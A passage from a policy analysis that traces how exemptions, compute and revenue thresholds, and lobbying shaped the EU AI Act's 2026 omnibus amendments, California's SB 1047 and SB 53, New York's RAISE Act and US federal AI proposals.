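Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent check before sale under one of the product laws listed in Annex I. Or it may be used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring, policing or border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show before sale that it complies. General-purpose models have separate rules, with their own compute threshold and open-source exemption.

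The Act became law in 2024, but its high-risk duties have not started yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due in August 2026. A month earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for products to August 2, 2028.

The table follows four exemptions from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 through the Council's position of December 2022 and Parliament's of June 2023.

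| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | 2024 law | 2026 omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and national security | Exclusively military uses | Military, defence and national security | Same as Commission | Exclusively military, defence or national security uses | No change |
| Self-assessed systems | No exemption | Exempt if "purely accessory" to a decision | Exempt unless an authority objects within three months | Exempt under four conditions, after the provider's own assessment | Shorter public registration |
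| Cars, trains, ships, aircraft | Left to their own laws | Same | Same | Same | Machinery joins them |
| Systems already in use | Exempt until a significant change | Same | Deadline added for public authorities | Exempt until a significant design change; public authorities have until 2030 | Later cut-off date |

### Military and national security

National governments widened the AI Act's military exemption in the Council. The Commission's draft exempted only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council added defence and national security, and extended the exemption to any type of organisation, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The 2024 law combines the Council's longer list of purposes with the Commission's word "exclusively". A face recognition system that a company sells only to an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act, but the Act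 applies if the company also sells it to ordinary police.

The governments had a legal reason for the national security exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But that may not settle what the EU can require of companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not escape EU privacy law just by citing national security when they made telecoms companies retain data. The EU might also have been able to impose duties on companies that sell AI to security services. The omnibus amended other paragraphs of the same article but did not change this exemption.

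### Systems that providers assess themselves

Under the Commission's draft, every system with an Annex III use was high-risk, even software that only sorted job applications by date. The Council and Parliament both wanted a filter to exclude some of these systems. Parliament's version required a provider seeking the exclusion to notify a national authority, which could object within three months.

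The 2024 law lets the provider decide whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, which rules out most software that scores applicants or borrowers. The provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, but no authority has to approve the decision first. Birgit Sippel, a Social Democratic member of Parliament, criticised this self-classification during the omnibus debate, according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*.

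The Commission's omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty. The negotiators restored it, according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, but they shortened the form. They deleted two items, including a summary of the provider's reasons for thinking its system was not high-risk. Anyone can still look up which of the four conditions a provider relied on. An authority can request the assessment to learn why the provider thought that condition applied, but a rejected job applicant has no right to request it.

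### Systems already in use

The first draft already exempted existing systems until they changed significantly, so this exemption needed no late amendment. Parliament added a deadline for systems that public authorities use, and the final law set it at August 2, 2030. Other existing systems have no deadline.

The omnibus widened the exemption. It moved the cut-off from August 2026 to the new start dates, so hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. It also explained, in recital 39, that selling one unit before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model, provided the design does not change. Recitals guide judges without binding them, but a manufacturer could reasonably rely on this one in its planning.

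Huber's objection to the coal-plant rules, that owners will avoid the trigger, also applies here. It matters most for software inside equipment, which may run unchanged for years. A developer that retrains its model every few months will probably lose the exemption soon.

For one duty, the omnibus instead gave existing products a fixed period to comply. Companies with image, audio, video or text generators on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to mark the output as AI-generated. We would expect a short delay like this if the aim was to spread the cost of refitting.

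### How the omnibus moved machinery

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B, the annex's other section, had eight laws on vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft, sectors where an authority typically approves a design before sale. For these products the Act does little more than classify the AI as high-risk. The Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it next writes rules under the sector's own law, but it has no deadline for doing so. The 2024 amendments had missed some of the aviation law's rule-making powers, and the omnibus added the "into account" instruction to seven more articles.

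The omnibus deleted machinery, the first entry in Section A, and added the 2023 Machinery Regulation to the end of Section B. An AI system that brakes a forklift before a collision can still be high-risk under the Act, but its maker no longer has to meet the Act's requirements.

The replacement for machinery is stronger than the one for aircraft. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The omnibus lists what they must reflect, including the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out the duties of companies that use the machines, such as an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, although workplace safety law may cover part of that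 duty.

### Who asked for it

The Commission's proposal of November 19, 2025 did not include the machinery change. Its title, as given in the German parliamentary copy, the Bundesrat's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), mentions only amendments to the AI Act and the aviation law. By June, the title in the European Parliament's text (2026) also included the machinery law.

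In February 2026 ten governments, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, urged the EU to clarify how the Act overlapped with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) went further and wanted all industrial sectors under the lighter regime. Parliament adopted its amendments in March. On April 22, in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection*, two of its negotiators, Hahn and Voss (2026), defended merging the two sections as a response to competition, not an attack on worker protection.

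That month Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised German chief executives that he would try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as Bracy reported. Talks then broke down at about 2 a.m. because Parliament wanted to move product laws to Section B and the Council resisted, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. On May 7 the two sides agreed to move only machinery. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

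Reuters (2026) reported that the exclusion of machinery followed calls from Siemens, the German engineering group, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. ZVEI (2026), the German electrical industry's association, reported that 48 industry associations supported the full merger.

### Whether machinery law already covers the risk

Industry groups argued that machine safety law already covers AI, so the Act made companies do the same work twice. CECIMO, the European machine tool makers' association, complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*. ZVEI wrote that the associations wanted a single check with the same level of protection, not weaker safety rules. The argument has some merit, since the Machinery Regulation, which starts to apply in January 2027, already requires an independent check of safety components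 that use self-evolving machine learning. It also requires safety software to record data on its decisions.

The 2024 Act had already made its requirements part of the product's existing assessment, so a machine maker did not need two separate certifications. In recital 37 of the omnibus, legislators wrote that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". In recital 42, they justified the machinery change by saying that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". Both statements could be true if the requirements differ but companies still have to work with two sets of standards and paperwork. That is a real burden, though smaller than the phrase "double regulation" implies.

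*AI omnibus* (2026), from the trade body DIGITALEUROPE, estimated that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. If the replacement rules offer equal protection, manufacturers will still have to check training data and report incidents, so much of that saving may disappear in 2028. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, criticised the savings estimates for the wider digital package as one-sided and noted that no comprehensive impact assessment supported the proposals.

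In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation responded with the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. The Machinery Regulation's recording rule partly addresses this problem, but the data is for the authorities, not the driver. The confederation also argued that standards from the AI Act, which manufacturers may rely on for now, cannot create protections that the law lacks.

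Their claim that the change leaves a gap until August 2028 is weaker, because the omnibus postponed the Act's duties for products in every sector until then. But the change makes the rules for machinery depend on the Commission. If the new requirements are late, a medical device will come under the Act's duties on August 2, 2028, but a forklift won't. Either Parliament or the Council could also veto the Commission's text.

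There is also some reason to worry about the content. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who negotiated for the EPP, welcomed the deal but called for "generally avoiding any additional requirements for AI in sector-specific legislation", according to the EPP Group. Yet the law he had just negotiated obliges the Commission to add such requirements for machinery.

### How much else the omnibus deregulated

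Voss's adviser Kai Zenner told Bracy that the package gave companies more time and removed machinery "largely from the law's scope", and called these minor steps. On that account, the machinery change is the only substantial deregulatory measure in the package, since a delay leaves the duties in place. The law firm Linklaters also described the original proposals as modest, and welcomed the delay and the machinery change. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too strict, found the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

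This underrates the new definition of a "safety component", which applies to every product in Section A. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or quality control no longer counts, and the provider determines the system's purpose. A system still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, but the seller of a driver-assistance feature could argue that the driver is responsible for braking, so a software failure endangers nobody by itself. Companies seeking a "human in the loop" exemption from US state laws make a similar argument.

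### Comparing lobby papers with the law

Campaign groups often print lobby papers and legal texts side by side to show an industry's influence. Germany's lobby register makes this easier by publishing position papers, including one from VDMA, the machinery makers' association.

| Request | Who made it | What the omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Move machinery to Section B | VDMA, ZVEI | Moved it |
| Move the other product laws too | ZVEI and allied associations | Left eleven in Section A, but the Commission may limit duties where a product law gives equal protection |
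| Relief for medical devices | DIGITALEUROPE, ZVEI | Left them in Section A |
| Relief for radio equipment | ZVEI | Excluded products that need an independent check only for non-safety reasons such as radio interference |
| Let the Commission fill in the details by delegated act, not implementing act | VDMA | Used delegated acts |

The exact match in the first row is weak evidence of copying, because there is only one way to ask for a law to move from Section A to Section B. A government official with the same idea would have used the same words. The last row is weaker evidence still, because the drafters had only two options. The long passage that the Illinois and Washington bank exemptions share is much better evidence.

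A comparison should also count the requests that failed, because printing only the first and last rows would make the associations look far more successful than they were. Industry probably got the move it wanted, but with conditions it had not written. VDMA complained during the talks that legislators had "burdened" the move with complicated new provisions, and preferred the original law to a halfway solution.

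Matching a clause to a source also requires ruling out other sources. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, attributes the package to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. That explanation doesn't fit the machinery clause, though it may be right about the package as a whole. The documented requests on machinery came mostly from European manufacturers and governments, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, called the deal a "missed opportunity".

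Members of the European Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but an entry normally gives only a date, an organisation and a subject. Written comments by governments are more useful. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects remarks from 21 governments, each under the country's name. Ireland asks for "financial institution" to be defined by a list of laws, like Annex I, and Germany refers to a position paper that it sent four weeks before the Commission's proposal. If Ireland's definition later appears in the Act, its source will be easy to trace.

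For machinery, public statements are the best evidence. Associations asked for a specific change, a party and a head of government adopted the request, and the negotiators granted part of it. Merz's promise can't have started this process, because Parliament had already adopted its position. Comparing wording will be more informative once the Commission drafts the new machinery requirements. These could be written in many ways, so if long passages match a manufacturer's earlier paper, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

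## Amendment records: frontier AI bills

Illinois and Colorado exempted banks by name, but frontier AI bills rarely exempt an industry that way. They cover models or developers above a numerical threshold and place few or no duties on the rest. California, New York and the EU all count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The best-known threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, was already in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models above it. Legislators therefore started with a compute threshold rather than adding one under pressure. The tests based on cost and revenue came later, in dated amendments, so they are easier to trace.

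### SB 1047: who was covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The March 20 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so the benchmark test would have brought more models under the law over time.

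| 2024 version | New models covered | Who answers for a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Largely the original developer |
| June 5 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in compute | The fine-tuner, above 25% of the original compute |
| June, after committee | Same, but an agency could change the FLOP number from 2027 | The fine-tuner, from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
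| August, as passed | Same | The fine-tuner, from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute also cost over $10 million |

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and Wiener narrowed it soon afterwards. At a town hall, he said he was "not looking to cover startups" and announced the $100 million test, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. The June text also dropped the benchmark test, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. To be covered, a model now had to meet two conditions, one of which depended on the price of computing.

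If renting 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million and the price then halves, a developer can use almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay outside the law. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP already cost about $70 million on newer chips. If so, the $100 million test was the real limit from the start, and the law would have exempted more powerful models each year. Mowshowitz expected little practical harm, because the biggest companies would spend far more than $100 million.

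The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then removed an exemption that let developers avoid most duties by certifying that a model had no dangerous capabilities. The state's Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers had to certify this before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee quoted the objection and agreed with it, but removed the exemption instead of repairing it. Every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks. The committee also closed a loophole that let a developer avoid most duties by copying its own model to other hardware.

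### The rule for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is cheap and can remove the safeguards that a developer trained into the model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained why this worried Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. Anyone could download a copy and disable its refusals, yet the bill could have required Meta to certify that such copies were safe. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats predicted that developers would stop releasing open models.

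The limits in the table addressed this by making fine-tuners responsible for the result if they did enough further training. The limits were high, though. The Assembly committee pointed out that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), while OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A developer could therefore be responsible for changes that strangers made with very little compute, even if those changes had large effects.

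A fine-tuning limit also divides the bill's critics. A low limit helps companies that publish weights, because responsibility passes sooner to whoever modifies the model. A high limit helps startups that build on other people's models, because fewer of them become "developers" with duties of their own.

Anthropic (2024) asked in July for a limit of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. In August Wiener added the $10 million figure without the percentage. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a protection for open source that no agency could change. At $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $30 million, so the $10 million test would have excluded nobody who met the FLOP threshold until prices fell by two thirds. Its main effect was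 to stop an agency from lowering the FLOP threshold far enough to reach small fine-tuners.

The final wording may also have left nobody responsible for cheap fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives". These included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the cost of doing so "exceeds ten million dollars". A copy whose safeguards had been removed for $5,000 would not have counted. The drafters probably meant to include fine-tuning below that cost and repeated a phrase from the definition of a covered model by mistake. A court might have closed the gap, because the original developer still had to plan for harmful modifications and take care that its own model did not "materially enable" a critical harm.

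### What the critics asked for

Open-weight developers, startups and the large labs wanted different things. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open models, feared that startups and universities would soon pass 10²⁶ FLOP. They asked for a duty to update the threshold regularly, and for a wider definition of open source that included licences with some restrictions. The bill's definition of open source had never exempted anyone, and the final text doesn't define the term. Open-weight developers got two practical concessions instead. One was the fine-tuning limit, and the other was that the duty to be able to shut down a model covered only the copies they controlled.

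The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups, according to Fortune (2024). In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the $100 million test "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. The point about fundraising is fair, but a startup that spends $100 million on computing for one model is not small in any ordinary sense.

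The letter also misstated other parts of the bill. It stated that at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold, but that threshold applied to the compute spent on fine-tuning a covered model, not to training a new one. It also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill defined "developer" to include only people who did the initial training or enough fine-tuning.

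Anthropic asked for fewer duties. The company accepted that developers of models costing over $100 million should publish a safety plan, but it didn't want the state to decide what was in the plan or to sue before any harm had occurred. It also wanted an agency to be able to *raise* the threshold, with no mention of lowering it. The August amendments gave Anthropic much of this:

- The planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared, although its board remained and an existing agency took over its main tasks.
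- Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- Certifying compliance under penalty of perjury became an ordinary statement.
- A rule that developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices disappeared.

Anthropic did not get all the changes it asked for. Cloud providers still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and developers still had to report incidents within 72 hours. In a letter that August, Anthropic (2024) still objected to both requirements, and to court orders before any harm. The August changes kept the same companies under the bill with fewer duties, so none was an exemption in the usual sense. That the amendments followed Anthropic's requests is good evidence of its influence, but Calvin also credited academics and open-source groups, several of which had asked for similar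 changes.

### The veto

Both chambers passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a threshold based on cost and computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

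By this argument, the law should cover more companies, including small ones with dangerous products. No industry group had asked for such a law. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener used its report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The bill kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a second test based on company size.

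### SB 53: fewer companies and fewer duties

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September the threshold was $500 million.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 after the July committee | SB 53 as signed |
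|---|---|---|---|
| Most duties apply above | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No duty |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
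| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the scope | A state agency, for FLOP only | The attorney general, within limits | The legislature, with yearly advice |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which heard the bill again on September 11, listed these cuts and said the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It also listed the removal of whistleblower protection for contractors and a change that made summaries of risk assessments for internally used models confidential. According to the California Legislature (2025), the September 2 version required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The legislature's summary of the September 5 version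 no longer mentions this duty.

The analysis records the reason for the cuts more plainly than most legislatures do, but it does not match each cut to the group that requested it. The industry groups' positions barely changed between July and September. In both months, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted more amendments. The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

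A company with less than $500 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model must still publish a basic report on each new one, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It is exempt from the larger duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes these duties as the bulk of the law. A lab could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and owe none of them while its revenue stayed below $500 million. By contrast, Colorado's failed 2025 bill would have counted money from investors as well as revenue when exempting small developers.

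SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models and no special rule for fine-tuners, but there is little need for either. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they personally use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a startup that adapts a downloaded model is outside the law. The law also leaves out the duties that had worried open-weight developers, shutdown and responsibility for other people's misuse, which can have the same effect for them as an exemption.

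The scope is also now harder to change. The July version let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" from 2027, though not to include less well-resourced companies. Under the law as signed, the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations for updates, which legislators can ignore (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

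### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in the California Assembly. Alex Bores sponsored it in the New York Assembly. Trade groups including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against it, then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Hochul signed the bill that December in return for amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026.

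| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
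| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The June text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, and the distilled model can have much of the stronger model's ability. California's law has no equivalent rule for distilled models. The June text also exempted universities when they did academic research.

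The deal mostly replaced New York's scope with California's. As with the bank exemptions in Illinois and Washington, one state's clause spread to another, but here the reason is clear. Companies wanted a single set of rules, and Governor Hochul could insist on one because the legislature needed her signature. Developers that spend heavily but have little revenue gained from the revenue test. The largest labs gained more, because the deal removed the only outright ban on releasing a model and cut the maximum fine by 90%. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and added an office that California doesn't have. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

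### The EU's threshold and open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions of the Council and Parliament contained this threshold, so it came from the closed negotiations of late 2023. During those negotiations, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, which young companies in France and Germany were building.

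The EU threshold is easier to correct than California's. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

The open-source exemption came out of the same negotiations. Parliament's 2023 text had expressly applied its duties to open-source foundation models. The final law exempts their providers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. Their two remaining duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are the most powerful ones.

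The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 made the boundaries more precise:

- A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Most smaller models are therefore outside these rules altogether.
- A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This is close to SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was 30% of its main threshold.
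- The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a rule that large companies need separate permission. Meta's Llama licence had a rule of this kind, for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.
- The developer must not charge for the model, whether directly or by making access depend on paid support.

The guidelines favour developers that really give their models away, and they are stricter than the definition Mozilla and its allies wanted in California. But they are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's courts could disagree.

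### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Members of Congress have put forward three other major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Their different duties affect open-weight developers differently:

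- **The FRONTIER Act,** Trahan's own bill, sets no binding federal safety standards. An open-weight developer would have most to fear from the power to block a release.
- **The MONITOR Act,** from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval matters more for open weights, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.
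- **The SAFE AI Act,** a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that included copies that strangers had modified, it would reopen the dispute over fine-tuning in SB 1047.

The sponsors of the last two bills should expect requests for an open-weight exclusion, because a developer can accept a duty to publish a safety plan far more easily than liability for every copy of a model.

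A separate group of senators negotiated a bill over the summer. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that had them, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The main weakness of a FLOP count is that it misses powerful models trained with little compute. A capability test avoids this, but a developer can't be sure whether the law applies until it has built the model. The senators had published no text by mid-September. By then, Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

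The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Preemption can exempt companies even if the law contains no explicit exemption. Suppose a federal law covers three companies and cancels every state law on frontier models. A fourth company that California now regulates would lose its state duties and gain no federal ones. This outcome would depend on how broadly Congress worded the preemption clause.

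### Who won exceptions to the 2025 moratorium

Congress had already tried preemption without any federal rules to replace the state ones. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, who managed the provision in the Senate, needed the vote of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

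Their deal of June 29 exempted that law and cut the ban to five years, according to Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions* (2025). The deal also exempted laws on deceptive business practices, child safety online, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. Each exemption applied only if the state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could have challenged even the protected laws in court. States that refused the ban would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds for AI infrastructure.

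The groups that won exceptions to the moratorium were organised and had a sympathetic senator, as Olson's theory and the theory of lobbying as help for allies both predict. Laws on hiring software or catastrophic risk got no exception. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

### Targeting or exemption

| Change | Who gained most |
|---|---|
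| SB 1047: $100 million cost test replaces the benchmark test | Newcomers, and any lab that trains powerful models cheaply |
| SB 1047: fine-tuners answer for heavily modified copies | Open-weight developers |
| SB 1047: permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Startups that adapt other companies' models |
| SB 1047: no new regulator, narrower penalties | The largest labs |
| SB 53: revenue test rises to $500 million | Well-funded labs with small sales |
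| SB 53: no audits, lower penalties | The largest labs |
| RAISE Act: California's scope, no ban on release | The largest labs, and labs with small sales |
| AI Act: lighter duties for open source | Open-weight developers below 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Senate draft: only the most advanced models | Possibly every developer except the top few |

The argument that thresholds are targeting rather than exemptions begins with the fact that these laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. An exemption for banks frees an organised industry from a law that covers everybody else. A compute threshold does roughly the reverse, since it applies to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wiener and the sponsors of SB 1047 said from the beginning that they wanted the bill to cover a few developers of the most powerful models. Wiener also rejected a proposal to license large training runs.

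FLOP counts also have practical advantages. The July version of SB 53 directed the attorney general to prefer simple definitions that developers could apply before training and outsiders could check. A FLOP count meets these criteria reasonably well. Benchmark scores aren't known before training, and a list of named companies would go out of date.

The argument that thresholds are exemptions is strongest for monetary thresholds. Two models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP are about equally dangerous even if one developer has $400 million in revenue and the other has $600 million. The $500 million revenue threshold appeared in a list of concessions to opponents, without evidence about risk. Protecting small companies from fixed costs explains having a revenue threshold, but not one this high, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford to write a safety plan.

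The FLOP test also becomes an exemption over time. The Assembly committee wrote in 2024 that a 10²⁵ model might eventually be capable of critical harm, and that the definition would then need updating. SB 1047 gave an agency the power to update it. SB 53 first moved that power to the attorney general, and a later amendment removed it. If the test was meant for targeting, the power to update it should have been the last thing to go. The committee analysis lists the removal among the changes made for opponents.

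The compute test and the cost and revenue tests probably have different origins. The 10²⁶ figure was in the bills before industry had amended them, and it came with a stated, if rough, theory of risk. The cost and revenue tests were added later in response to objections, much as the bank clause was added to Colorado's bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator argued well for newcomers, which may be why legislators kept returning to newcomers' concerns. The largest labs never got exemptions, but they did get shorter lists of duties. Amendment records show these reductions as clearly as they show exemptions, but someone searching a statute for exemptions would miss them.

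## Lobbying records and leaked documents

Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are public, so anyone can check them against the amendments that followed. Companies make most of their requests in private, and outsiders learn about them from leaks, public-records requests and people who later describe what they did. Official lobbying filings cover many more companies, but in much less detail.

### Amazon in Virginia and Washington

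For *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), Reuters reporters reviewed hundreds of internal Amazon documents and interviewed more than 70 lobbyists, advocates, policymakers and their staff. They concluded that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

The clearest case is Virginia's 2021 privacy law, which Amazon drafted. The company's contract lobbyist gave the text to State Senator David Marsden, who introduced it. Marsden confirmed this to the reporters, and a sponsor's confirmation is strong evidence of authorship. The law lets companies collect and analyse smart-speaker recordings without customers' consent, which benefits Amazon as the maker of Alexa. It also doesn't let consumers sue.

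It's less clear that Amazon wrote the bank exemption, which most later states copied. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the political reform group Issue One, quotes Marsden telling a committee that he had entertained "all kinds of amendments" from business. Amazon had little to gain directly from exempting banks. It may have included the clause to stop them opposing the bill, or the banks may have asked for it.

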